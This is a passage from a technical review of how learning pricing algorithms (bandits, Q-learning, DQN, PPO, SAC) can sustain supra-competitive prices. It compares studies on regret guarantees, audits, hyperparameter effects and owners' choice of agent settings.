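There are no production costs. The competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price about 2.08. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when the seller's own price rises by 1. The oblivious seller then estimates the effect of its own price as −1 + 0.4r instead of −1. If r settles at the same value for both sellers, their long-run price is

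2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

The agents charge the competitive price when r = 0 and the monopoly price when r = 1. They charge 1.25, less than the competitive price, when their prices move in opposite directions (r = −1).

Wu and Zeevi prove that oblivious sellers' average prices settle if exploration fades slowly enough to average out the noise, but the level at which they settle depends on chance. In simulations where both sellers used the same fading schedule, prices ended above the competitive level in most runs. When one seller explored much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level.

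With constant exploration, prices converge to the competitive equilibrium, apart from the random changes that exploration adds. The proof requires exploration to be strong compared with the effect of rivals' prices on demand. In simulations, prices converged even when this condition was missed by a factor of 10 to 100.

Constant exploration permanently reduces sellers' revenue. If the random price changes are typically about 0.22, each seller in the example loses 0.05 per period, or 2% of its revenue. Informed sellers can explore less and less and still reach the competitive price, and they earn more than oblivious sellers in the same market.

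Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller should choose to be informed, which would make the market competitive. Their conclusion assumes that oblivious sellers keep exploring, because each wants to learn more than its rival. Two oblivious sellers that stick to the same schedule of decreasing exploration could still earn more than they would at the competitive price.

### A rival that never reacts

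All the protective results so far restrict how both sellers learn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high when only one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, even if that algorithm also has no swap regret. The other seller only has to draw its price from the same distribution in every period, which requires no memory and involves no threats.

In the main version of their model, two sellers have no costs and choose from a grid of prices up to 1. One customer always buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price is at most two steps above zero, so it approaches zero as the grid becomes finer. The argument has five steps, with approximate numbers for a very fine grid:

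1. The rival picks every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.5, and a no-regret learner must end up charging it in almost every period.
2. The rival makes the sale when its random price is below 0.5. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per period. The learner earns 0.25, and the customer pays 0.375 on average.
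3. Any rival strategy that does at least as well as random pricing also earns at least 0.125. Call its average profit c. To earn this much, the rival must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. Otherwise it would fall short of c even if it made every sale.
4. The learner could therefore have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least c²/8. Since it has no regret, it earns at least that much in the long run.
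5. The customer's average payment equals the two sellers' combined profit. It therefore stays above a fixed level, even as a finer grid brings the competitive price down to zero.

The proof guarantees only tiny levels. With c at 0.125, step 4 gives the learner a profit of only 0.002. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the rival's best fixed distribution for grids of up to 200 prices, the average price was about 2/e, or 0.74.

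A continuous version of the game shows where 0.74 comes from. Suppose the rival charges at least p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns 0.37 on average from any price in this range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. In 37% of periods, the rival charges 1 and loses the sale. In the other periods, it charges less than the learner and makes the sale. Averaged over all periods, the rival also earns 0.37, so the two sellers together earn 0.74.

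If the learner has no swap regret, the two sellers' algorithms form an approximate equilibrium, since neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to another algorithm. The rival could undercut the learner for a while, but the learner would then lower its own price. Ordinary learning therefore deters the rival from undercutting, although neither algorithm is programmed to punish it.

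The same result suggests that firms will not adopt protective algorithms on their own. If both sellers used no-swap-regret algorithms, prices would fall almost to zero and neither would earn much. Once one seller commits to such an algorithm, the other can earn far more by drawing high prices from a fixed distribution.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove a version with logit demand, provided customers respond strongly enough to price differences. In both versions, customers always buy from someone. In the baseline market, some would stop buying at high prices, which would limit the rival's gain.

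### Whether this counts as collusion

In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts the result but argues that it should not be called collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and here one of them prices competitively. He adds that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a manipulative rival from one that naively charges too much.

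The disagreement has little effect on what customers pay, but it matters for detection. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) argues that auditing both sellers for swap regret would catch the rival. In the 0.74 example, the rival could have charged slightly less than the learner in every period and earned nearly 1 instead of 0.37. An audit of the learner alone would find nothing wrong.

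A designer can run this audit directly on a simulation's price records. In the baseline market, two agents that both charge 1.78 in every period each have a swap regret of at least 0.028 per period, which is the extra profit either agent would earn by cutting its price to 1.66. The audit cannot distinguish collusion from a failure to learn, so the designer still needs the best-response test.

Regulators face a harder problem because they may not know a seller's costs. Hartline's review cites simulations in which Q-learners that charged high prices passed the audit because those prices would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

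### Which guarantees protect customers

The table shows what each guarantee or learning rule means for customers in the markets studied here.

| One seller | The other seller | What customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No external regret | No external regret | Possibly high prices if the cheaper seller takes every sale |
| Mean-based | Mean-based | Competitive prices or close to them in the long run |
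| No swap regret | No swap regret | Competitive prices in the long run |
| No swap regret | Fixed distribution of high prices | High prices |
| ε-greedy, constant exploration | The same | The low price in the prisoner's dilemma, apart from experiments |
| UCB | An identical copy | High prices if profits contain little noise |
| UCB | A different bandit | Close to competitive prices in simulations |
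| Oblivious, fading exploration | The same | Prices that depend on chance |
| Oblivious, constant exploration | The same | Competitive prices on average, if exploration is strong enough |

A designer who controls every agent can give them all mean-based or no-swap-regret algorithms and make their random choices independent. The agents will learn faster if they can see what every price would have earned. The designer should still measure prices at the end of training, because the guarantees apply only in the long run.

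When firms choose their own algorithms, a guarantee on one seller's algorithm protects that seller more than its customers. Hartline shows that a rival can exploit some mean-based learners by playing one way for half the game, then switching while the learner still relies on averages from the first half. An algorithm with no swap regret resists this kind of manipulation in games where both sides know the payoffs, but it still charges high prices if its rival makes them the best response.

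These algorithms are also a poor choice for agents that share a fishing ground. Regret holds the other agent's catch fixed, so an agent that limits its own catch to encourage restraint in the other will appear to have made a mistake.

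## Using deep reinforcement learning

Bandits and Q-tables store every estimate separately, so an agent that has tried one price learns nothing about a slightly higher one. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes last period's prices as input and returns either Q-values or a choice of price. In the baseline market of *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (Hettich, 2021), the network has 1,647 weights, while a table has 3,375 cells. With three sellers, the network needs 1,679 weights and the table 50,625 cells.

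All of a network's estimates depend on the same weights, so one update changes many estimates. Suppose an agent cuts its price to 1.66 after both sellers charged 1.78, and a price war follows. The agent's estimate for that cut will usually fall, and so will its estimate for cutting to 1.66 after both charged 1.74. A table-based agent would have to try the second cut separately. Because of this, a network can learn from fewer periods.

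Sharing weights also changes how mistakes persist. In a table, the estimate for an untried price never changes, which is how agents get stuck at a high price. In a network, that estimate changes whenever the agent updates its estimate for a similar price, which can make it more or less accurate.

### Three algorithms and their new settings

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values, usually explores with the ε-greedy rule, and learns from random batches of the past experiences in its replay buffer. For each experience in the batch, it adjusts the weights to reduce

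[π + δ × max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where Q_old comes from an older copy of the network that the agent refreshes only occasionally, so that the target does not move with every update.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that directly outputs the probability of each price. The agent collects a batch of play, raises the probability of prices that earned more than expected, and then discards the batch. A clipping rule limits each change. With a clip range of 0.2, an agent that gave a price a 10% probability gains nothing more in training by raising that probability above 12%.

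Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor draws a price from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on last period's prices. An entropy bonus rewards the actor for keeping its choices random, so the agent can explore widely in some situations and hardly at all in others.

Designers of deep reinforcement learning agents have to choose several settings that a tabular learner does not need, such as the buffer length, the batch size and the strength of the entropy bonus. Because these agents reuse old experiences, counting training periods also understates how much training they do. An SAC agent that trains for 50,000 periods and draws 128 experiences in each uses 6.4 million experiences, while a tabular Q-learner that trains for a million periods uses one million.

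### Early evidence that networks speed up collusion

Hettich trained pairs of DQN agents in the baseline market for 100,000 periods. Profits first fell towards the competitive level, because undercutting is the best response to a rival that prices mostly at random. After about 20,000 periods, when the exploration rate had dropped to roughly 19%, the agents began to raise prices. They ended with a mean profit gain Δ of 0.63. Hettich's tabular Q-learners reached 0.67 but needed a million periods. Hettich gives 30 price changes an hour as the maximum on Amazon, and at that rate 100,000 periods take less than five months.

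The DQN agents also passed a test in which Hettich made one of them charge the competitive price for one period. Both charged low prices in the next period, but after five periods their prices had nearly returned to the old level. The cut was unprofitable on average, though Hettich did not calculate full best responses, so longer deviations might still have been profitable.

Hettich chose the buffer length and learning rate with a grid search over buffers of 500 to 10,000 experiences. Small buffers led to nearly competitive profits. Profits matched those of the tabular learners only with buffers of about 5,000 or more and learning rates around 0.001, which Hettich used for the main results. The 0.63 therefore shows what DQN agents can reach with suitable settings.

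The network's inputs also mattered. With three sellers, Δ was 0.30 when each agent saw every seller's last price and 0.57 when it saw only the average, lowest and highest of those prices. With four sellers, this summary raised Δ from below 0.20 to 0.36. Hettich suggests that the summary hides small price changes that would otherwise distract the agents. Simplifying the inputs to help agents learn may therefore also help them coordinate.

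### A comparison in which networks price competitively

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the opposite. They compared tabular Q-learning, DQN and PPO in three markets, with 15 possible prices and 20 runs for each case. The first was the baseline market. In the second, products were identical and cost nothing to make, total sales were 1 minus the lower price, and the cheaper seller served every buyer. The third was the same as the second but limited each seller's supply to 0.6. DQN and PPO trained for 100,000 periods, and tabular Q-learning for a million. The table shows approximate profit gains over the last 10,000 periods.

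| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller takes all sales | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, with limited supply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The price grid may account for every positive figure in the two network columns. In the baseline market, it can produce a Δ of 0.12 without any coordination. In the other two markets, the grid has 15 evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, so the lowest price above cost is 0.071. If both sellers charge it, Δ is 0.27 and neither can gain by changing its price alone. With limited supply, both charging 0.143 is also a competitive equilibrium, with a Δ of 0.49, because a seller that undercuts cannot serve the whole market. The tabular learners' Δ of 0.5 in that market is close to this figure, but the grid does not explain their result because their prices were mostly near the monopoly level.

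Deng and colleagues also paired tabular learners with different learning rates. The agent with the higher rate charged less and earned more. The difference was largest with rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and it nearly disappeared with rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Averaging over both agents hides this difference, so a designer should record each agent's profit separately.

Like Han, they attribute DQN's low prices to random replay. But Hettich's agents also sampled randomly from their buffer and still reached high prices and learned to punish, so random replay alone cannot explain the low prices.

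### High prices from soft actor-critic

The October 2026 version of Kevin Michael Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* is the most detailed test of a newer algorithm. Frick trained 100 pairs of SAC agents in the baseline market for 50,000 periods. The agents could charge any price between about 1.43 and 1.97, saw both sellers' last prices and maximised average profit per period.

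The final mean profit gain was about 0.30, with runs ranging from 0.10 to 0.60. This is well below the tabular result of 0.85 and also below the roughly 0.40 that two agents would earn by pricing at random. The profit level by itself is therefore no evidence of coordination, and the case for collusion depends on how the agents respond to price cuts.

To test this, Frick switched off learning and randomness, let each pair settle for 50 periods, and then forced one agent to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period against its rival. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of cases. The abstract describes these cases as simulations, but the results count each agent's deviation separately, so deviating was unprofitable for both agents in at most 36% of runs.

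In the cases that passed, the rival responded with a low price and both agents then returned gradually to high prices. In one run that Frick examines closely, prices had two resting points, one well above the competitive level and one close to it. Prices climbed back to the higher point after a small deviation but stayed at the lower one after a large deviation. A designer who tries only one size of price cut could miss this difference.

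Agents can pass the test without colluding. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still nearly competitive, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, more than at the end. An agent that already charges the competitive price has little to gain from changing it. The share of unprofitable deviations fell to 29% after 30,000 periods as prices rose, then increased to 36% as some agents learned to punish. Frick also found only a weak correlation, 0.20, between passing the test and earning higher profits.

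### How small the profitable deviations are

Where deviations were profitable, they typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. Over all cases, the median gain was 0.003% and three quarters of the gains were below 0.017%. These figures are averages over 100 periods, which shrinks any one-period gain a hundredfold, so they are weak evidence that the remaining pairs were almost collusive.

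Under the demand formula, a Δ of 0.30 corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.56 and earning 0.258 each. A seller making the best one-period cut, to about 1.51, earns 0.260, a gain of 1%. Even if the rival never reacted, the gain averaged over 100 periods would be only 0.01%. We would therefore expect tiny gains even without any punishment, because prices are not far above the competitive level.

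Frick repeated the unprofitable price cuts for five periods, and 83% of them remained unprofitable. This test covers some longer deviations, but not plans that respond to what the rival does. In the tabular study by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profitable deviations were often plans of this kind.

### What average reward does to patience

An average-reward agent judges a choice by how far each later profit lies above or below its long-run average, without discounting:

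Q(s, a) = (π − average profit) + value of the next state

An average-reward agent gives a loss next month as much weight as a gain today. Suppose an agent immediately gains 0.028 by undercutting a shared price of 1.78, then loses 0.072 in a single period of punishment. An agent that discounts future rewards would find this cut profitable if its discount factor were below 0.39. An average-reward agent would always count it as a loss, even if the punishment came much later. Agents trained with this method are therefore patient enough for threats of punishment to work.

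Frick and Hettich chose average profit because, unlike discounted profit, it still gives a single ranking of strategies when agents use a network with fewer weights than a table has cells. Such a network cannot hold the best action for every state at once, as a table can, so improving its strategy in one state may worsen it in another. When Hettich trained DQN agents against a fixed tit-for-tat rival, the version using discounted profit kept oscillating, while the version using average profit learned smoothly and ended close to the best possible play.

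The test still needs a discount factor to measure what a deviation is worth to an impatient firm. Frick used 0.95 to match the earlier tabular work, and found that almost all profitable deviations gained at most 1%. With a lower discount factor, more deviations would count as profitable, even though the agents' behaviour would be the same.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies in the next table all use the baseline market, two sellers and one period of memory.

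| Study | Algorithm | Periods | Profit gain Δ | How the settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hettich | DQN | 100,000 | 0.63 | Grid search for buffer and learning rate |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | DQN | 100,000 | 0.1 | Same network for both algorithms, no individual tuning |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | PPO | 100,000 | 0 | Same network for both algorithms, no individual tuning |
| Frick | SAC | 50,000 | 0.30 | Random search |
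| Frick, side result | PPO | 5,000 | Above 0.80 | Not reported |

The algorithm alone does not predict the price. PPO agents ended at the competitive level in one study, but in another they earned more than 80% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition. Frick found that the high-priced agents kept their prices high whatever their rival did, so a rival could have exploited them. Their high prices came from a failure to learn, but harmed customers as much as collusion would have.

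Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found the reverse order, with PPO agents colluding more than DQN agents. Their sellers had limited stock and 20 periods to sell it, like airlines filling a flight. PPO agents reached 0.43 on a scale similar to Δ after 20,000 periods of play, and DQN agents reached 0.23 after a million. In theory, the deadline rules out collusion. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so sellers will cut prices then whatever happens earlier, which removes the threat of punishment from the period before, and so on back to the first. The DQN agents had learned only part of this, because they raised prices during each sale and undercut each other near its end.

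Training time and observation explain little of the gap between the two DQN results, because Hettich's agents and those of Deng and colleagues ran equally long, with 15 prices and the same view of the market. Buffer length is a more likely cause, though the description of the 2025 experiments gives neither the buffer length nor the learning rate. Hettich's agents priced competitively with small buffers, as did Han's network agents with a buffer of 2,000. Friedrich and colleagues also found that larger buffers raised prices. They suggest that with a larger buffer, one price cut by the rival is less likely to appear in the next batch, so the agent does not overreact to it.

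*Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021) provides similar evidence from deep deterministic policy gradient, a relative of SAC, in a market where competition should drive prices down to cost. Agents with a buffer of 50,000 rounds had not fully converged after 100,000 episodes, while those with a buffer of 5,000 rounds converged after about 50,000 episodes. With a long buffer, an agent keeps learning how to respond to its rival's old behavior, which can delay competition even if no agent punishes another.

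The studies also use the word collusion differently. Deng and colleagues (2025) measured only prices and profits, so their finding that tabular learners collude more means that these learners charged higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) counted a run as collusive if the two prices were similar and the price index exceeded 0.05. In the baseline market, 62% of DQN runs met this definition, although their average price index was close to zero. The first grid price above the competitive level has an index of about 0.07, so two DQN agents that both charged it would count as colluding.

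That objection does not apply to the SAC agents in the 2024 comparison, which could choose any price. In the baseline market, 80% of their runs counted as collusive, compared with 24% for PPO agents that could also choose any price. This agrees with Frick's finding that SAC can keep prices above the competitive level, though an index of 0.05 is a low threshold for counting a run as collusive.

### How tuning can decide the result

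Researchers usually tune a network until it performs well, and their measure of good performance can favour high or low prices. Hettich adopted settings that matched the profits of tabular learners. In 2024, Deng and colleagues fixed one agent at the competitive price and chose the learning rate and discount factor that brought the other to that price fastest. Agents tuned this way are good at competing with a rival that never changes, but the test does not show whether they can learn to cooperate with a rival that adapts.

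Frick searched settings at random but did not state the criterion for choosing among them. Changing the settings mainly affected how many agents learned effective punishments, so the 36% figure applies to only one configuration. The buffer could hold 100,000 experiences, twice the length of a run, so the agents never discarded any. The critic's estimates also started high to encourage exploration, and high starting estimates can themselves raise prices in tabular learning.

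Low prices from an untuned network may only mean that the agent cannot learn a conditional strategy. Arslan and colleagues trained a language model by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, and never saw it collude, although a tabular learner passed the same test in the same market. They traced part of the failure to shared weights. In a small test problem, agents with a shared representation always cut their price after a high-price state, while an agent with a separate cell for each state did so only 1% of the time. The network's internal summary did not distinguish the case in which only the rival had cut its price.

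Before the main experiment, a designer should give each agent two practice rivals. One always charges the competitive price, and the other cooperates until the agent undercuts it. An agent that earns close to the maximum against both can learn either competitive or cooperative pricing. If it fails against the second, its low prices in the main experiment are weak evidence of what a better-trained agent would charge.

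### Which settings to sweep

Friedrich and colleagues provide the widest set of sweeps, with 40 runs for most values. Their market is unusual, so the directions in this table may not hold elsewhere, but they help show what needs testing.

| Setting | What they found |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Low rates made both algorithms more competitive |
| DQN buffer | Longer buffers raised prices and made the two agents' prices less alike |
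| DQN update interval | Less frequent updates raised prices, up to a point |
| PPO passes over each batch | More passes raised prices |
| PPO parallel copies of the market | Very many copies made prices competitive |
| Initial exploration or entropy | Little effect |

Engineers often add parallel copies just to speed up training. With many copies, each batch contains many different random paths of play. Friedrich and colleagues think this noise hides the rival's strategy, so the agent learns the competitive response. A team that moves its training to faster hardware could change prices without intending to.

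A designer should vary the buffer size from about 500 experiences to the length of the whole run, and the learning rate by a factor of ten in each direction. For PPO, the designer should also vary the number of passes and the number of parallel copies separately, and for SAC, the entropy target. Each combination needs dozens of runs, because Δ ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 across Frick's runs at identical settings. It also helps to train some agents with discounting and others with average reward, because this choice affects both their patience and the stability of learning.

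With two sellers, 15 prices and one period of memory, a network agent still has only 225 states, so the designer can write its trained strategy as a table and compute the exact best response, as for a Q-learner. If prices are continuous, a fine grid gives a good approximation in this two-seller case. When prices are high under only some of the settings in the sweep, this calculation shows whether the agents learned to collude under those settings or failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable.

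## Choosing training partners and anticipating rivals' settings

In most experiments so far, two agents with identical costs and settings trained only with each other. A designer can change this setup by adding agents, letting them come and go, giving them different costs or settings, or training them separately. The setup also changes when firms pick their own agents' settings, and no firm controls what its rivals pick.

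### More sellers, turnover and unequal costs

In older laboratory experiments with people, two sellers often kept prices high without communicating, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did. The number of sellers matters less for Q-learners. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the profit measure Δ was still 0.56 with four sellers, and larger groups generally punished a forced price cut longer and harder than pairs did. With three sellers, more exploration and slower learning reversed about half of the drop in Δ. These sellers also played best responses more often, at least by the 2020 check, so the recovery in profit doesn't seem to come from poor learning. A designer who adds sellers without adding exploration will therefore overestimate how much the extra competition helps customers.

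Calvano and colleagues also let one seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 periods in some runs and 10,000 in others. The remaining sellers could see whether it was there. Δ fell below 0.60, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in equilibrium play, and punishments were so mild that many price cuts were profitable. The researchers attribute this to larger tables and greater uncertainty. But with one permanent seller and one that comes and goes, the permanent seller's table grows only from 3,375 cells to 3,600. The bigger problem in that case is probably that the two sellers share the market only half the time, so they get half as much practice with each other. Longer training might undo part of the effect.

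Cost differences had a much smaller effect. Δ was 0.81 when one seller's cost was 75% of the other's, 0.76 when it was 50%, and 0.71 when it was 25%. Relative to its competitive profit, the high-cost seller gained more from the high prices than the low-cost seller. To maximise joint profit, the low-cost seller would have to serve more of the market. That could leave its rival worse off than under competition, and the sellers cannot compensate each other with payments. The agents settled on a division that suited the high-cost seller and gave up some joint profit. Collusion between unequal sellers seems to be harder for people than for the agents. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a study of unequal Q-learners that choose quantities, cites an experiment in which people in an asymmetric market could not sustain collusion without communicating.

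### When one agent keeps learning for longer

Differences in learning settings matter more than differences in cost. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, trained pairs of agents in the baseline market, fixing one agent's exploration decay at 10⁻⁵ and varying the other's. The agent whose exploration faded more slowly earned more. Once its partner had settled on a fixed strategy, it could learn to exploit that strategy. Grondin and colleagues conclude that high profits for both sellers depend heavily on their having the same settings.

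An agent usually exploits a fixed high price by undercutting it, so customers may benefit too. Staggered entry creates a similar imbalance, because the newcomer trains against an agent that has largely stopped exploring.

### Agents trained apart and deployed together

A firm usually can't train its agent with the rival it will face, and coordination mostly collapses when agents from different training runs meet. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether self-interested owners would choose agents that restore coordination. They model this choice as a game between the owners, called a meta-game, in which each owner picks a type of pretrained strategy and a rule for adapting it after deployment.

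An example from the prisoner's dilemma shows why both choices matter. Suppose tit-for-tat, which copies its rival's last move, meets win-stay-lose-shift just after both have defected. If neither learns, they never cooperate in the same period. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates alone, then tit-for-tat does, then both defect and the cycle repeats. If win-stay-lose-shift keeps learning while tit-for-tat stays fixed, win-stay-lose-shift learns to always cooperate. In the simulated meta-game, neither owner gains by choosing differently.

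For the main test, Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the baseline market, with various learning and exploration settings but the same settings within each pair. They then sorted the 1,000 strategies by how much each earned with its training partner and against a rival that played a best response:

- Low-profit strategies ranked in the bottom third with their partner and the middle third against a best response.
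- Exploitable strategies ranked in the top third with their partner but the bottom third against a best response.
- Robust strategies ranked in the top third on both measures.

Owners could also deploy an untrained agent with a random strategy. The learning rate after deployment was 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Agents from separate runs then played for 10,000 periods, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. The profit from every period counted.

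The table lists meta-game equilibria, in which no owner gains by switching to another option. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from average profits rounded to two decimals.

| Sellers' costs | Periods | What owners choose | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Exploitable strategies, fast learning | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | A mix of exploitable strategies with fast learning and robust ones | 0.4 |
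| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | Mostly robust strategies, slow learning | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1, with lower starting values also available | 10,000 | Robust strategies, lower starting values | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Low-profit strategies, slow learning | 0.3 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Mostly robust strategies for the high-cost seller, low-profit ones for the low-cost seller, slow learning for nearly all | 0.3 |

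Luo and colleagues emphasise the top two rows, where Δ reached about 0.7 and 0.5 during play. The averages are lower because they include the time the agents spent adapting to each other. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 0.8 with hardly any adaptation.

Owners who never coordinated can thus reach high profits through rational choices, but how high depends on details. Lowering both costs from 1 to 0.8 was enough to produce an equilibrium with low-profit strategies. With a narrower range of learning rates, from 0.3 to 0.7, the exploitable strategies dropped out of the equilibrium and Δ was around 0.4.

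Starting Q-values had a similar effect. The researchers rescaled each trained agent's Q-values so that the highest matched either the monopoly profit or a level halfway between competition and monopoly. High values keep an agent changing its strategy, which probably gives two agents that weren't trained together more chances to settle on a high price. An owner that expects an exploitative rival does better with lower values.

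Unequal costs weakened coordination, though perhaps less than Luo and colleagues suggest when they write that collusion no longer persists. The high-cost seller earned about 0.19 per period and the low-cost seller 0.36, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition. It is also unclear whether the high profits in the other rows come from collusion, because the researchers found no evidence of credible threats (punishments that an agent would gain by carrying out) among the pretrained pairs.

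They also pretrained language models and agents based on UCB, the deterministic bandit algorithm. Each kind had at least one equilibrium with high profits. UCB agents generally kept prices higher than Q-learners did, but an untrained Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 was a best response to most of them. Choosing UCB is therefore risky for an owner whose rivals can choose something else.

### Owners who choose how much to explore

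Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves a result about two owners who each choose only a constant exploration rate, between 0 and 1, for a memoryless Q-learner. The agents then play the same game forever, and each owner receives its agent's average profit. The game must be symmetric, with actions ranked from least to most cooperative. Both players must earn more when both cooperate more, each must gain when the other cooperates more, and the least cooperative action must be a strict equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma, first-price auctions and a version of the baseline market meet these conditions.

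The theorem holds that every equilibrium between the owners is collusive, by which Conjeaud means only that both earn more than at the competitive equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose one agent never explores and the other does. Sooner or later, the explorer happens to play the competitive action many times in a row. During that run, the non-explorer's estimates for all other actions sink below the long-run value of competing, and it competes forever after. The explorer learns to compete too but keeps experimenting, which costs it money and benefits its rival.
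2. If neither agent explores, some starting values lock both into cooperation. Others lead to competition, but neither agent can do worse than that in the long run. Since starting values are random and cover the whole range of possible payoffs, both owners expect to earn more than under competition.
3. Zero exploration by both is therefore an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium both agents must explore, and an owner that earned no more than the competitive profit could do better by switching to zero exploration.

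The gain that the theorem guarantees an owner can be very small. In the two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, a rival that explores at a rate of 10% charges the high price by chance in 5% of periods. An agent that never explores then earns 0.95 × 0.223 + 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.230, barely more than the competitive 0.223, and the explorer earns 0.218. The theorem also doesn't contradict Xu and Zhao, whose memoryless agents explore very rarely but never stop exploring.

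Conjeaud simulated a market with the baseline demand and 15 prices, trying 40 exploration rates for each owner. There were two equilibria, one with zero exploration and one in which both owners explored more than would have maximised their joint profit. From most starting points, owners who kept improving their choice of rate would move towards the second.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why owners explore too much. In one version, each player earns 3.4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3.7 and the other player earns 1.7. At moderate exploration rates, the agents alternate between phases of cooperation and defection, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's account of coupling. The agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting pays, and it profits until its rival learns the same. Raising one's own rate makes these one-sided phases longer and more frequent, but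 it shortens the phases of joint cooperation. If the rate is too high, cooperation disappears, which limits how far owners will raise it.

As the number of players grows, each player's exploration does less damage to overall cooperation, so each is more tempted to explore. When Conjeaud fixed the exploration rate at 0.079, average payoffs fell as players were added, but they fell much further when players chose their own rates. Experiments that give every seller the same fixed exploration rate may therefore understate how much an extra seller helps customers.

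### Owners who choose how fast to learn

Owners can also profit from slow learning, even if their agents are certain to end up competing. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two sellers that each choose between a high and a low price. Each seller's agent adjusts its probability of charging the high price in whichever direction raises current profit. Undercutting is always more profitable, so both probabilities fall to zero. The owners choose only the learning rates, and they count discounted profit from the start.

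With T, R, P and S as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, α₁ as agent 1's learning rate and y as its rival's probability of charging the high price, agent 1's own probability falls at the speed

(α₁ / 2) × [y × (T − R) + (1 − y) × (P − S)]

If undercutting a high price gains at least as much as matching a low one (T − R ≥ P − S), an owner always benefits from faster learning, because its agent reaches the low price sooner and the rival's agent moves toward it no faster than before. Both owners would therefore choose the highest learning rate available.

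Fast learning has a drawback when an agent gains more by matching a low price than by undercutting a high one. In an example with T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3, matching a low price gains 2 and undercutting a high one gains 1. As one agent's probability of charging the high price drops from 0.9 to 0, its rival moves toward the low price about 80% faster. An owner that speeds up its agent's learning therefore shortens the period in which it can profit from the rival's high prices.

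If both agents start with a probability of 0.9 and the discount rate is 1, the owners settle on learning rates of about 0.479. Prices then take 2.5 units of time to become competitive, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so owners who are twice as patient choose agents that learn half as fast.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that owners can choose slow learning in equilibrium, but only under certain conditions on the payoffs and starting prices. The two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel seems not to meet them. Matching a low price there gains 0.105 and undercutting a high one only 0.030, but the equation for a slow-learning equilibrium between very patient owners has no solution. If both owners in that market learned at the same speed, either would gain by learning slightly faster.

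### Whether high prices require coordinated settings

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, argue that if firms chose their agents' settings independently, prices would end up nearly competitive. In their view, the high prices in earlier experiments depend on someone choosing both agents' settings together. They call this orchestration and regard it as explicit collusion.

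Their market has two sellers, seven prices from 0 to 6 and no production costs. The cheaper seller serves all customers, and each Q-learner sees its rival's last price. Each owner chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and a constant exploration rate of at most 0.5, with ten possible values for each. This gives 1,000 combinations per owner and a million pairs. The researchers simulated each pair 40 times, with 40,000 periods per run. Owners care about average profit over the whole run, so exploration costs them money.

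In the only equilibrium, both agents have a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Whenever no change in settings could help one owner without hurting the other, the two agents have different settings. Typically, a patient agent that learns fast and explores a lot faces a short-sighted one that learns slowly and explores little, and the short-sighted agent earns more.

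Carissimo and colleagues also conclude that no self-interested owner would let exploration fade, as it did in Calvano and colleagues' agents. Their simulations don't support this, because owners could choose only constant exploration rates. An agent that still picks a random price in 28% of periods after months of trading gives up profit, and its owner might well prefer a rate that falls.

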